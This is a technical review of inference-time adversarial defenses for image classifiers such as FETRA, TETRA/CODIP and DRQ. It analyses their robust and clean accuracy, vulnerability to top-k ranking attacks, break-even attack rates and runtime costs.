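The base classifier's top-k accuracy on attacked images is the upper limit for FETRA. More precisely:

robust accuracy = (top-k accuracy) × (share of shortlists containing the true class in which re-ranking picks it)

Blau and colleagues published enough figures to estimate both factors for one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50 trained under ℓ2 with radius 3.0. Under attack, its top-20 accuracy is about 60%. FETRA's accuracy is 45.75%, so re-ranking picks the true class in roughly three quarters of the shortlists that contain it (45.75 / 60 ≈ 0.76). The base classifier alone classifies 30.85% of images correctly, which is about half of those whose shortlist contains the true class.

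The true class therefore ranks between second and twentieth on another 29% of images. FETRA's net gain of 14.9 points is about half of that. FETRA probably corrects more than half of these images but misclassifies some that the base classifier had right, since it also lowers accuracy on clean images.

The 60% is approximate because it comes from a graph of results under PGD, whereas the two accuracies were measured under AutoAttack. The true class probably ranks higher on AutoAttack's images, because AutoAttack stops altering an image once the classifier misclassifies it. If top-20 accuracy on those images were 70%, for example, re-ranking would pick the true class in only 65% of the shortlists that contain it.

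Ordinary attacks often leave the true class near the top of the classifier's ranking. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) compared rankings before and after an attack, using a score that gives the most weight to the highest places. Untargeted attacks mainly affected first place, often only swapping the top two classes, while targeted attacks disturbed the top of the ranking more. This is good for a shortlist, but it reflects the attacker's goal, since an attacker who only needs a wrong answer has no reason to push the true class below second.

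### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, alone and with FETRA. Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and used all 50,000 validation images.

| Classifier and training threat | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 3.0 | ℓ2 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 3.0 | 57.90% → 51.51% | 24.82% → 40.64% | 5.26% → 22.10% | 30.85% → 45.75% | 10.35% → 34.00% |
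| WideResNet-50-2, ℓ2 3.0 | 66.91% → 63.27% | 30.86% → 47.68% | 6.19% → 25.23% | 38.27% → 53.35% | 12.85% → 38.36% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.42% → 55.75% | 28.96% → 40.45% | 8.12% → 17.97% | 7.06% → 18.03% | 0.39% → 4.42% |
| WideResNet-50-2, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 68.41% → 60.44% | 37.80% → 48.44% | 12.84% → 25.44% | 7.03% → 20.18% | 0.21% → 4.24% |

On seen threats, FETRA gains between 10.6 and 15.1 points, more than TETRA gained on CIFAR-10. The largest gain on an unseen threat is 25.5 points. The 2023 paper reports a smallest gain of 9 points, but the two ℓ∞-trained classifiers gain only 4 points against the ℓ2 attack with radius 6.0. That attack may push the true class out of the top 20, or the class may stay on the list but re-ranking fails to select it. It is impossible to tell which without top-20 accuracies for these classifiers.

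For the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, the seen-threat attack lowers the base classifier's accuracy by 27 points but FETRA's by less than 6. FETRA may be much more robust, or the attack may be a weak test of FETRA because its images were made to fool the base classifier.

In 2025, Blau and colleagues added TTE, which averages over flipped and cropped copies, to the comparison. On the two ResNet-50s, TTE gained 1.5 and 2.1 points against the seen threats, while FETRA gained 14.9 and 11.5. The team also tested FETRA on three vision transformers trained under ℓ∞ with radius 8/255, two on ImageNet and one on Flowers, a set of flower photographs in 103 classes. It gained 10.8 to 12.0 points against the seen threat and lost 1.0 to 3.7 points of clean accuracy, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks. The transformers' ImageNet accuracies are not comparable with those in the table, because they were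 tested on a different selection of images.

The gains were much smaller when the attacked images were made against other networks. Blau and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on images from three attacks run against a group of substitute models, with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. These attacks lowered the base classifiers' accuracy by 8 to 16 points, and CODIP Top-k regained only 0.9 to 2.2 points. In the AutoAttack test on seen threats, FETRA regained between a third and just over half of the lost accuracy. The comparison is loose because the radius and the images differ between the two tests. But smaller gains are plausible, because an attack on a substitute model can't be set to stop just past the tested classifier's decision boundary, where errors are easiest to correct.

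### Pushing the true class off the list

Schwinn and colleagues chose not to use a shortlist for DRQ under attack because an attacker could push the true class off it, possibly into last place. This is easy to do on ordinarily trained networks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, measured how far an attack lowers the rank of the true class. They argued that the usual losses are designed to cause an error quickly and do little to the rest of the ranking. An attack using cross-entropy raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. In one of their examples, the correct class has a probability of 0.64 and the two wrong classes have 0.29 and 0.07, so the attack pushes the first wrong class up about four times as hard as the second. The leading wrong class receives a growing share of the push as its lead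 increases.

Their alternative subtracts the average cross-entropy over all C classes:

L(f(x), y) − (1/C) Σ_c L(f(x), c) = (1/C) Σ_c z_c − z_y

Here z_c is the score of class c before the network converts scores to probabilities. The cross-entropy of a class is the logarithm of a sum over all classes, minus that class's score. The logarithm is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the attack lowers the true class's score relative to the average and pushes up the scores of all the wrong classes equally.

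Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, using an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255 and 20 attack steps. Attacks using cross-entropy fooled the network on every image and left the true class at an average rank of 753 out of 1,000. Attacks using a loss that compares only the true class with the strongest wrong class also fooled it on every image, with an average rank of 391. With the new loss, the true class came last on every image. Attackers can get almost the same result without a new loss, since dividing all the scores by 8 before computing ordinary cross-entropy gave an average rank of 999.6.

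Other attacks control the whole shortlist. In *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, Zhang and Wu (2019) made ordinarily trained ImageNet networks output up to five wrong classes, chosen and ordered by the attacker. *QuadAttack* (2023) defines success the same way. An attacker needs less against FETRA, which fails whenever the true class is missing from the shortlist, whatever the order of the others.

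None of this shows that the same attacks would work on the adversarially trained classifiers that FETRA uses. Zhang and colleagues' tables include no such classifiers, and their attack radius was four times the usual one for ImageNet under ℓ∞. Adversarially trained classifiers should also be more resistant. A class with a probability above 1/21 is always in the top 20, so an attacker has to reduce the true class's probability to about 4.8% or less to remove it from a shortlist of 20. Adversarial training makes this harder by keeping that probability high on attacked images.

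Blau and colleagues answered the objection with their own attack, ranking projected gradient descent (RPGD), which is PGD with a loss based on the rank of the true class. A rank is a whole number, so a small change to the image usually leaves it the same, and the gradient is zero. RPGD therefore uses a smooth approximation of sorting, in which ranks change gradually with the scores.

On the ℓ2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50, RPGD lowered top-k accuracy by up to 5 points more than PGD did when k was large, and by 2.5 points more at k = 20. PGD was the stronger attack when k was small, so a careful attacker would try both. Blau and colleagues concluded that the loss in top-k accuracy was negligible compared with FETRA's gain of 14.9 points on the same classifier.

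This is good evidence that the shortlist is harder to attack than Schwinn and colleagues feared, at least for this classifier and this ranking loss. However, the 2.5-point drop is in top-20 accuracy, which is only an upper bound on FETRA's accuracy. FETRA is right only if the true class is on the shortlist and also has the shortest distance. An attacker can break whichever condition is easier for each image, but RPGD targets only the first.

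The earlier figures suggest that the gain depends heavily on the second. With RPGD, top-20 accuracy would be about 57.5%. If re-ranking still picked the true class in 76% of the shortlists containing it, FETRA's accuracy would be about 44%, well above the base classifier's 30.85%. If an attack on the distances reduced that share to 54%, the gain would disappear. The ranking loss of Zhang and colleagues, which Blau and colleagues adopted for their 2025 tests, also leaves out the distances. A stronger test would keep the true class's score low and also make the change towards some wrong class on the shortlist shorter than the change towards the true class.

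### Whether the filter itself adds accuracy

CIFAR-100 is small enough to run the method both with and without a shortlist. The table shows results for two WideResNets trained under ℓ∞ with radius 8/255. On each network, TETRA and FETRA use the same step size and penalty, so they differ only in the filter.

| Attack on the base classifier | WRN-28-10: base | TETRA | FETRA | WRN-70-16: base | TETRA | FETRA |
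|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 62.40% | 55.18% | 57.95% | 69.15% | 59.83% | 62.47% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 (seen) | 32.06% | 37.61% | 38.73% | 36.90% | 44.66% | 46.09% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 12.47% | 19.72% | 19.87% | 13.64% | 23.81% | 23.48% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 38.32% | 45.86% | 47.56% | 40.86% | 51.32% | 53.06% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 18.86% | 32.79% | 33.01% | 17.20% | 37.02% | 36.19% |

Under attack, the filter raises accuracy by 0.65 points on average. It adds 1.1 to 1.7 points against the two weaker attacks, but against the two stronger ones it makes almost no difference to the smaller network and lowers the larger network's accuracy by 0.3 and 0.8 points. A stronger attack probably pushes the true class out of the top ten more often, and the filter then removes it in some cases where TETRA would have found it.

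The filter helps most on clean images, where it adds 2.8 and 2.6 points. TETRA alone lowers the smaller network's clean accuracy by 7.2 points, and the filter recovers more than a third of that. FETRA runs the same searches as TETRA, so it can only have corrected images on which TETRA picked a class ranked eleventh or lower. TETRA must therefore have picked such a class on at least 2.8% of the clean images, even though the true class was in the top ten. Searches that got stuck close to the original image would explain these choices.

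In 2023, Blau and colleagues called the filter "just a speed-up method", citing the small average difference it makes. In 2025, with the same CIFAR-100 figures, they wrote that the shortlist can improve accuracy by leaving out irrelevant or noisy classes. The first description is about right for robust accuracy. On the smaller network, FETRA gains 6.7 points on the seen threat with the filter and 5.6 without it. The second description fits the clean results better, but it assumes that the true class is consistently in the top k, and a ranking attack is designed to break that assumption.

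On the smaller network, whether the method beats DRQ on the seen threat also depends on the filter, because DRQ's 38.22% accuracy lies between TETRA's and FETRA's. But DRQ searched all 100 classes, and a shortlist might have improved its accuracy too.

The 2025 supplement tests different shortlist lengths on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255. With a shortlist of one class, the method always returns the base classifier's answer, so the first column of figures gives that classifier's accuracy.

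| Attack | k = 1 (base classifier) | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 | k = 10 (all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.33% | 86.37% | 85.79% | 85.63% | 85.21% | 84.86% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 (seen) | 60.77% | 66.45% | 67.12% | 67.12% | 66.97% | 66.96% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 25.44% | 32.70% | 34.72% | 34.97% | 34.72% | 35.15% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 66.72% | 73.98% | 75.14% | 75.12% | 74.91% | 74.84% |
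| ℓ2 1.0 | 35.01% | 49.67% | 53.30% | 53.55% | 53.31% | 53.32% |

Clean accuracy falls with every class added to the shortlist. Blau and colleagues write that a larger k leads to better robustness, but robust accuracy hardly changes after k = 5.

Choosing between only the top two classes (the k = 2 column) gives 5.7 of the 6.2 points that TETRA gains on the seen threat, or 92%, and at least three quarters of the gain against the stronger attacks. On these images, TETRA mostly reverses a swap between first and second place, the same kind of change that the 2022 comparison of rankings found after untargeted attacks. An attack that moved the true class to third place would defeat a shortlist of two, but nothing in AutoAttack rewards this.

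### Diffusion classifiers

Other methods that test each class separately have the same problem when there are many classes. A diffusion model is a network that learns to generate pictures by predicting the random noise in noisy ones. Many also take a class as input, and their predictions should be most accurate when that class matches the picture. Such a model can therefore classify a picture by trying every class and choosing the one with the smallest prediction error.

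Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned these errors into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_c exp(−e_c), where e_y = E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

In this formula, x_t is the image after adding noise ε at level t, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise given class y. The weight w_t depends on the noise level, and E averages over noise levels and random noise. The formula assumes that all classes are equally common. Before computing the errors, the method changes the image slightly to raise its likelihood under the model, which brings it closer to the model's training images.

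The score partly resembles TETRA's distance. Chen and colleagues showed that an ideal diffusion model would favour the class whose real examples lie closest to the input, as measured by a weighted average of the differences.

The diffusion classifier had 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with radius 8/255, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. Chen and colleagues used adaptive attacks, computing gradients through the defence (exactly or with BPDA) and passing them to AutoAttack at each step. DiffPure, an earlier defence, uses a diffusion model to clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its accuracy fell from a reported 71.29% to 44.53% when the attack used exact gradients. FETRA's main results have not been tested against an attack of this kind, so its gains and the diffusion classifier's were measured with very different tests.

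For every noise sample, a basic diffusion classifier needs a separate prediction for each class, which means a thousand predictions on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues avoid this by changing the network's last layer so that one pass outputs the noise predictions for all classes.

Mei, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, replace the per-class predictions. They assign each class a fixed pattern of pixels, made from random vectors that they adjust to be at right angles to one another. A diffusion model learns to translate an image into the pattern for its class, and the classifier outputs the class whose pattern is nearest to the result. The model translates each image once, in a few steps, however many classes there are. The simpler task also let them shrink the network from 237 million parameters to 9.4 million.

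Both designs consider every class, so an attacker cannot exclude the true class by pushing it below a cutoff. However, they require a network built and trained for the purpose, whereas FETRA can use an existing adversarially trained classifier.

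## What the methods cost: CODIP, clean accuracy and runtime, 2025

Methods that reuse an existing classifier avoid training a new one, but they take much longer per image than a single forward pass and misclassify some unaltered images that the base classifier gets right. In 2023, Blau and colleagues named both problems as the main subjects for future work. Their follow-up paper, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025, describes a way to adjust how much clean accuracy is lost and gives new measurements of time and memory.

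### What CODIP added to TETRA

CODIP (conditional transformation and distance-based prediction) is TETRA under another name. The two papers report the same main accuracies for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the clean-accuracy losses from 2023 remain. The new results include comparisons with TTE, tests with attacks made against other networks, and tests on three vision transformers.

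The transformers use the XCiT architecture, whose attention layers compare feature channels instead of image patches. The table gives accuracy without and with CODIP Top-k, where k is 20 for ImageNet and 10 for Flowers.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 (seen) | ℓ2 3.0 | ℓ2 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 84.70% → 81.00% | 58.70% → 67.30% | 32.60% → 44.00% | 45.20% → 60.00% | 14.50% → 27.50% |
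| XCiT-M, ImageNet | 89.55% → 87.70% | 63.80% → 72.80% | 33.70% → 45.70% | 45.70% → 61.40% | 11.20% → 22.10% |
| XCiT-S, Flowers | 79.30% → 78.30% | 62.40% → 69.80% | 39.60% → 50.40% | 55.60% → 68.40% | 23.20% → 45.70% |

Flowers has the best balance of all the tests, with gains of 7.4 to 22.5 points and a loss of one point in clean accuracy. The two ImageNet transformers also lose less clean accuracy than most of the convolutional networks, but this is probably because of the images used. Blau and colleagues tested the transformers on a selection of ImageNet images published with a toolkit for transfer attacks. They used the same selection for two convolutional networks, which appear to be the WideResNet-50-2s from their main ImageNet test. The ℓ∞-trained network had 91.10% clean accuracy on the selected images and lost 0.1 points with CODIP, compared with 68.41% and a loss of 8.0 points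 on the full validation set. The transformers would probably lose more on the full set too.

### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

Adversarial training sets a network's balance between clean and robust accuracy, but CODIP users can change it afterwards by adjusting the step size α. Blau and colleagues advise a larger α for more robust accuracy and a smaller one for more clean accuracy.

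The CODIP paper tests step sizes (α) from 1.1 to 2.1 on the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 under an ℓ∞ attack with radius 16/255. At α = 1.5, the value used in the paper's main results, CODIP gains 14 points of robust accuracy and loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy. The paper reports a gain of up to 25 points from changing the step size. Its graph covers clean accuracies from 75% to 90%, so the largest gain may reduce clean accuracy by more than 10 points.

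This is a favourable example, because the base classifier fails on almost every attacked image. The step size has much less effect on the seen threat. On the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, and values outside that range lowered both. The advice therefore applies only within a range that the user has to find for each network.

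The penalty weight γ also affects the balance. The 2025 supplement varies it on the same WideResNet, with α = 0.1 and 30 steps:

| Attack | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 300 | γ = 500 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 34.01% | 81.33% | 84.86% | 84.58% | 79.47% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 (seen) | 33.84% | 67.13% | 66.96% | 66.08% | 63.63% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 29.76% | 38.47% | 35.15% | 32.78% | 29.80% |
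| ℓ2 0.5 | 35.29% | 74.02% | 74.84% | 73.94% | 69.46% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 41.65% | 57.05% | 53.32% | 49.42% | 42.41% |

Lowering γ from 300 to 100 reduces clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises accuracy against the two stronger attacks by 3.3 to 3.7 points, but makes almost no difference against the seen threat. Raising γ above 300 lowers accuracy in every case. At γ = 10 the method fails, and its accuracy is even higher on images under the stronger ℓ2 attack than on unaltered ones. The penalty is then so weak that the searches can change an image a great deal even when it already belongs to the target class, so the distances provide little information.

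DRQ's settings affect its balance between clean and robust accuracy, so Blau and colleagues aren't quite right that other inference-time methods have a fixed balance. When Schwinn and colleagues switched DRQ's searches from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 on their strongest CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 89.22% to 89.62%, slightly above the base classifier's 89.48%, and worst-case robust accuracy fell from 64.41% to 62.94%.

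### How many images must be attacked before the method pays

The 2023 paper calls the loss of clean accuracy slight. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, accuracy falls from 90.83% to 87.40%, which means 37% more errors on unaltered images. Accuracy falls from 69.15% to 59.83% on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16 when CODIP searches all the classes, and from 57.90% to 51.51% on the ℓ2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a shortlist of 20.

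Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered, L the loss of clean accuracy and G the gain in robust accuracy. The method changes overall accuracy by

qG − (1 − q)L

which is positive when

q > L / (L + G)

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, L is 3.43 and G is 9.42 on the seen threat, so CODIP improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than 27% of the images. The table gives this break-even share for CODIP and DRQ, for the seen threat only.

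| Classifier and threat model | Clean accuracy lost with CODIP | Robust accuracy gained with CODIP | Break-even share, CODIP | Break-even share, DRQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 3.43 | 9.42 | 27% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ2 | 3.56 | 6.76 | 34% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 2.33 | 6.09 | 28% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞ | 2.91 | 6.14 | 32% | 6% |
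| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞, all classes | 9.32 | 7.76 | 55% | under 1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, ℓ∞, shortlist of 10 | 6.68 | 9.19 | 42% | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2, shortlist of 20 | 6.39 | 14.90 | 30% | not tested |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, ℓ2, shortlist of 20 | 3.64 | 15.08 | 19% | not tested |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ∞, shortlist of 20 | 6.67 | 11.49 | 37% | not tested |
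| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, ℓ∞, shortlist of 20 | 7.97 | 10.64 | 43% | not tested |

These break-even shares are high for most uses, since few systems receive attacked images a quarter of the time. They also depend on the reported gains being accurate. If a stronger attack halved the gain, the break-even share would rise from 27% to 42% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and from 30% to 46% for the ℓ2-trained ImageNet ResNet-50. If the gain disappeared, as Hedge Defense's did, the method would never improve overall accuracy.

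DRQ improves overall accuracy at a much smaller share of attacked images than CODIP does, because it hardly changes clean accuracy. CODIP is more robust than DRQ on the seen threats, but by so little that its overall accuracy is higher only when more than 56% to 78% of images are attacked, depending on the CIFAR-10 network. TTE adds less robustness, but on the ResNet-50 it also raised clean accuracy, from 90.83% to 90.99%, so it improves that network's overall accuracy whatever share of images is attacked.

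The case for CODIP is stronger on unseen threats, where its gains are often larger. The ResNet-50's break-even share is 13% against the ℓ2 attack with radius 1.0, compared with 27% on the seen threat. An error on an attacked image may also do much more harm than an ordinary one, especially if the attacker chose the image because misclassifying it would have serious consequences. If it does ten times the harm, G counts ten times as much, and the ResNet-50's break-even share on the seen threat falls to about 3.5%.

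The same calculation can help a user choose the shortlist size. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, a shortlist of two classes lowers clean accuracy by 0.96 points and raises accuracy on the seen threat by 5.68, so it improves overall accuracy when more than about 14% of inputs are attacked. Extending the shortlist to five classes lowers clean accuracy by another 0.58 points and raises accuracy on the seen threat by only 0.67 more, so the extension helps when more than 46% of inputs are attacked. Going from five classes to all ten lowers both accuracies.

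### Counting gradient steps

Runtime depends on how many gradient steps a method takes and how many can run at once. DRQ takes 40 steps per class and CODIP takes 30, so with ten classes DRQ needs 400 steps per image and CODIP needs 300. CODIP would need 30,000 steps per image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a shortlist of 20 classes reduces this to 600.

A gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, so it takes longer than classifying the image once. Croce and colleagues found that Hedge Defense, which uses 20 steps, takes 46 times as long as the base classifier, or about 2.3 forward passes per step. At that rate, CODIP's 300 steps would take as long as roughly 700 forward passes if they ran one after another.

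The steps within one search must run in order, but searches for different classes are independent and can run at the same time. A graphics processor (GPU) can treat ten copies of the image as a batch and advance all ten searches together, which takes 30 rounds instead of 300. DRQ can do the same, because the attack on the "cat" example depends only on the result of the "cat" search. It would then take 40 rounds.

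### Two timing tables that disagree

Blau and colleagues published inference times in 2023 and again in 2025. Both tables give times as multiples of the base classifier's, with images processed one at a time. On CIFAR-100, the times for CODIP are for a shortlist of ten classes, while DRQ searches all 100.

| Classifier | DRQ, 2023 | DRQ, 2025 | TETRA or FETRA, 2023 | CODIP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
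| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 160× | 1,192× | 23× | 144× |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 117× to 119× | 1,441× | 26× | 126× |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 290× | 1,510× | 127× | 240× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 686× | 14,128× | 27× | 123× |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 1,380× | 15,193× | 121× | 246× |

(The 2025 paper labels the last network a WideResNet-28-10, apparently by mistake.)

DRQ's 2025 runtimes are consistent with searching the classes one at a time. They equal 3.0 to 3.8 forward passes per gradient step on all five networks and grow about tenfold from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. CODIP's runtimes are consistent with searching the classes in parallel, since on the ResNet-50 it takes 144 times as long as the base classifier whether it tests five classes or ten.

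Most of CODIP's speed advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the implementation. DRQ took about eight times as long as CODIP on the ResNet-50, although it needs only a third more gradient steps. If its searches ran in parallel, it should take perhaps a third longer. The 2025 paper reports that CODIP Top-k is up to 100 times faster than DRQ, but in that comparison CODIP searches five classes and DRQ searches a hundred. Schwinn and colleagues could also have used a shortlist, but they avoided one under attack for security reasons.

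The 2023 figures are harder to explain. TETRA's 30 successive steps supposedly took only 23 times as long as one forward pass, although each step includes a forward pass. The base classifier's time must have included something else, such as loading the image or copying it to the GPU. A fixed overhead like this makes a slow method look relatively faster, because it increases the base classifier's time by a much larger proportion.

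But a different base time cannot fully explain the increases, since it would change both methods' figures by the same factor. The increases were similar on the ResNet-50, 7.5-fold for DRQ and 6.3-fold for CODIP, but on the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10, DRQ's figure rose 12-fold and CODIP's less than 5-fold. In 2023, DRQ also took only five to six times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the code ran some of its searches in parallel at the time.

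The GPU also changed, from a GeForce RTX 3080 to an RTX A6000. A faster GPU speeds up the base classifier too, so by itself it should change the ratios less than this. It can still affect them, because a large GPU is mostly idle when it classifies one small image and can run extra searches in little additional time. Croce and colleagues warned that such ratios depend on the architecture, the infrastructure and how well the code is optimised. Neither paper gives times in seconds, which would have made the two tables much easier to compare.

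The 2025 figures are probably the better guide to CODIP's delay on a single image, since they are at least large enough to cover a few forward passes per round. By these figures, CODIP takes 126 to 240 times as long as the base classifier on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it takes 90 times as long with a shortlist of 10 classes and 133 times as long with 20. TTE takes 7 to 11 times as long as the base classifier on the same GPU.

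### Memory and busy servers

Running searches in parallel saves time but uses memory. Blau and colleagues report the largest batch of images that fits on the A6000:

| Classifier | All classes | Shortlist of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 150 | 300 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 128 | 256 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 36 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 12 | 280 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 3 | 65 |
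| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | not tested | 80 |

For each network, the batch size multiplied by the number of classes is nearly constant. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 has room for 1,500 image copies, enough for 150 images with ten classes each or 300 with five. The ImageNet ResNet-50 has room for about 400, so even one image with all 1,000 classes would not fit.

A program could still search the classes in three groups, so memory alone does not rule out full CODIP on ImageNet. Runtime is a bigger obstacle. Going from 10 to 20 classes added 43 times the base classifier's runtime, or 4.3 times per class. If that rate continued, 1,000 classes would take more than 4,000 times as long as one forward pass. At 5 milliseconds per pass, the 50,000 validation images would take about 12 days, and repeating the test for four attacks would bring the total to about two months per network.

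The batch sizes also show why timing one image at a time understates how much computation CODIP needs. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, testing ten classes takes only 6% longer than testing five (126 versus 119 times as long as the base classifier), but the ten-class version fits half as many images on the GPU. A busy server can fill the GPU with different users' images, which leaves no idle capacity for the extra searches. The time per image is then closer to proportional to the total number of gradient steps, so halving the shortlist should nearly double the number of images the server can process in a given time.

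### What a larger base model would buy

A user with a hundred times the computation available could also choose a larger network. The WideResNet-70-16 has roughly seven times as many parameters as the WideResNet-28-10 and needs about seven times as much computation per forward pass. The table compares CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255.

| Method | Inference time relative to its own base classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
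|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1× | 87.33% | 60.77% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with CODIP | 126× | 85.00% | 66.86% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1× | 91.09% | 65.88% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with CODIP | 240× | 88.18% | 72.02% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 1× | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WideResNet-70-16 alone comes within a point of the robust accuracy of the smaller network with CODIP, has 6 points more clean accuracy and needs far less computation. The two networks were trained differently, so its advantage doesn't come only from size. The comparison also favours CODIP, because its robust accuracy was measured under attacks on the base classifier, whereas AutoAttack targeted the larger network directly.

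The WideResNet-94-16 beats both CODIP results on both measures in a single forward pass. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained many networks to learn how robustness depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They fitted the loss with

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

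where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and dataset. The exponents α and β determine how quickly larger N and D help, and B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Using these results, the team exceeded the previous best robust accuracy, 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16, by about a point with a network a third of the size and the same training budget. This is almost the opposite of CODIP's approach, because better use of the training budget made inference cheaper.

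Training the WideResNet-94-16 on 300 million synthetic images took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A forward pass of the WideResNet-70-16 takes roughly 80 billion operations, so CODIP with ten classes needs about 5.5 × 10¹³ operations per image. For fewer than about 18 million images, running CODIP therefore takes less computation than training a network like the WideResNet-94-16 from scratch, but that network already exists and doesn't need to be trained again.

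Further improvements from scale will be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times their own compute budget. In their small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. A real gain of 6 points from an inference-time method would therefore be valuable if it could be added to the best network's accuracy. CODIP gained about as much on the WideResNet-70-16 as on the WideResNet-28-10, but Blau and colleagues did not test it on the 2024 network.

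More recent evidence is limited. The 2025 vision transformer with 74.97% robust accuracy also needs only one forward pass. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, across models trained in many different ways. It tested random changes, masks and image corruptions, so the result is weak evidence of how size affects resistance to AutoAttack.

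## Where the gains come from

DRQ and CODIP raised robust accuracy in nearly all of their developers' tests, and there are three plausible explanations. The gradients towards each class may carry information that a single forward pass does not use. The methods may smooth out small regions of error around attacked images. Or the attacks may have stopped just past the decision boundary, where errors are easy to correct.

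All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results. If the gain comes from extra information, it should remain under a stronger attack. If it comes from smoothing, it should disappear once the attacker finds wide regions of error, and if it comes from weak attacks, it should shrink as soon as the attack continues past the decision boundary. DRQ's results for individual attacks fit smoothing and weak attacks better than extra information. CODIP's main results come from attacks on the base classifier, which makes it much harder to tell the explanations apart.

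### No gain with a two-class linear classifier

Neither method can improve a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier computes a score z = w · x + b from the image x, where w has one weight for each colour value in x. It outputs "cat" if z is positive and "dog" if z is negative, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

DRQ first moves the image towards each class as far as the radius R allows. This changes the score by at most R·D, where D is the dual norm of w. For ℓ∞ searches, D is the sum of the weights' absolute values. For ℓ2 searches, it is their Euclidean length. The quantification attack then takes back αR·D. Each class's final lead over the other is:

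cat: z + (1 − α)R·D

dog: −z + (1 − α)R·D

Both classes gain the same amount, so the class that was ahead at the start is still ahead at the end. For example, if an attack has lowered a cat picture's score to −0.2, "dog" starts 0.2 ahead. When R·D is 3 and α is 0.5, each class gains 1.5, so "cat" ends with a lead of 1.3 and "dog" with 1.7. DRQ therefore still misclassifies the picture as a dog.

TETRA's search for a class balances the loss against the length of the change. At the minimum, the two gradients cancel, which gives a distance of

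d = (1 − p)‖w‖₂ / γ

where p is the probability of the target class after the change. If both classes moved the same distance, the class that started ahead would have the higher p, and the formula would then require a shorter distance for it. The class already predicted therefore always wins. With the same score of −0.2, a weight length of 2 and γ = 0.5, the distance is 0.80 to "cat" and 0.69 to "dog".

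TETRA's actual steps have a fixed length, so a search may stop early or jump back and forth over the minimum. With a linear classifier, this can make the two distances equal but cannot reverse their order. When they are equal, the program has to break the tie using something unrelated to the image, such as class order.

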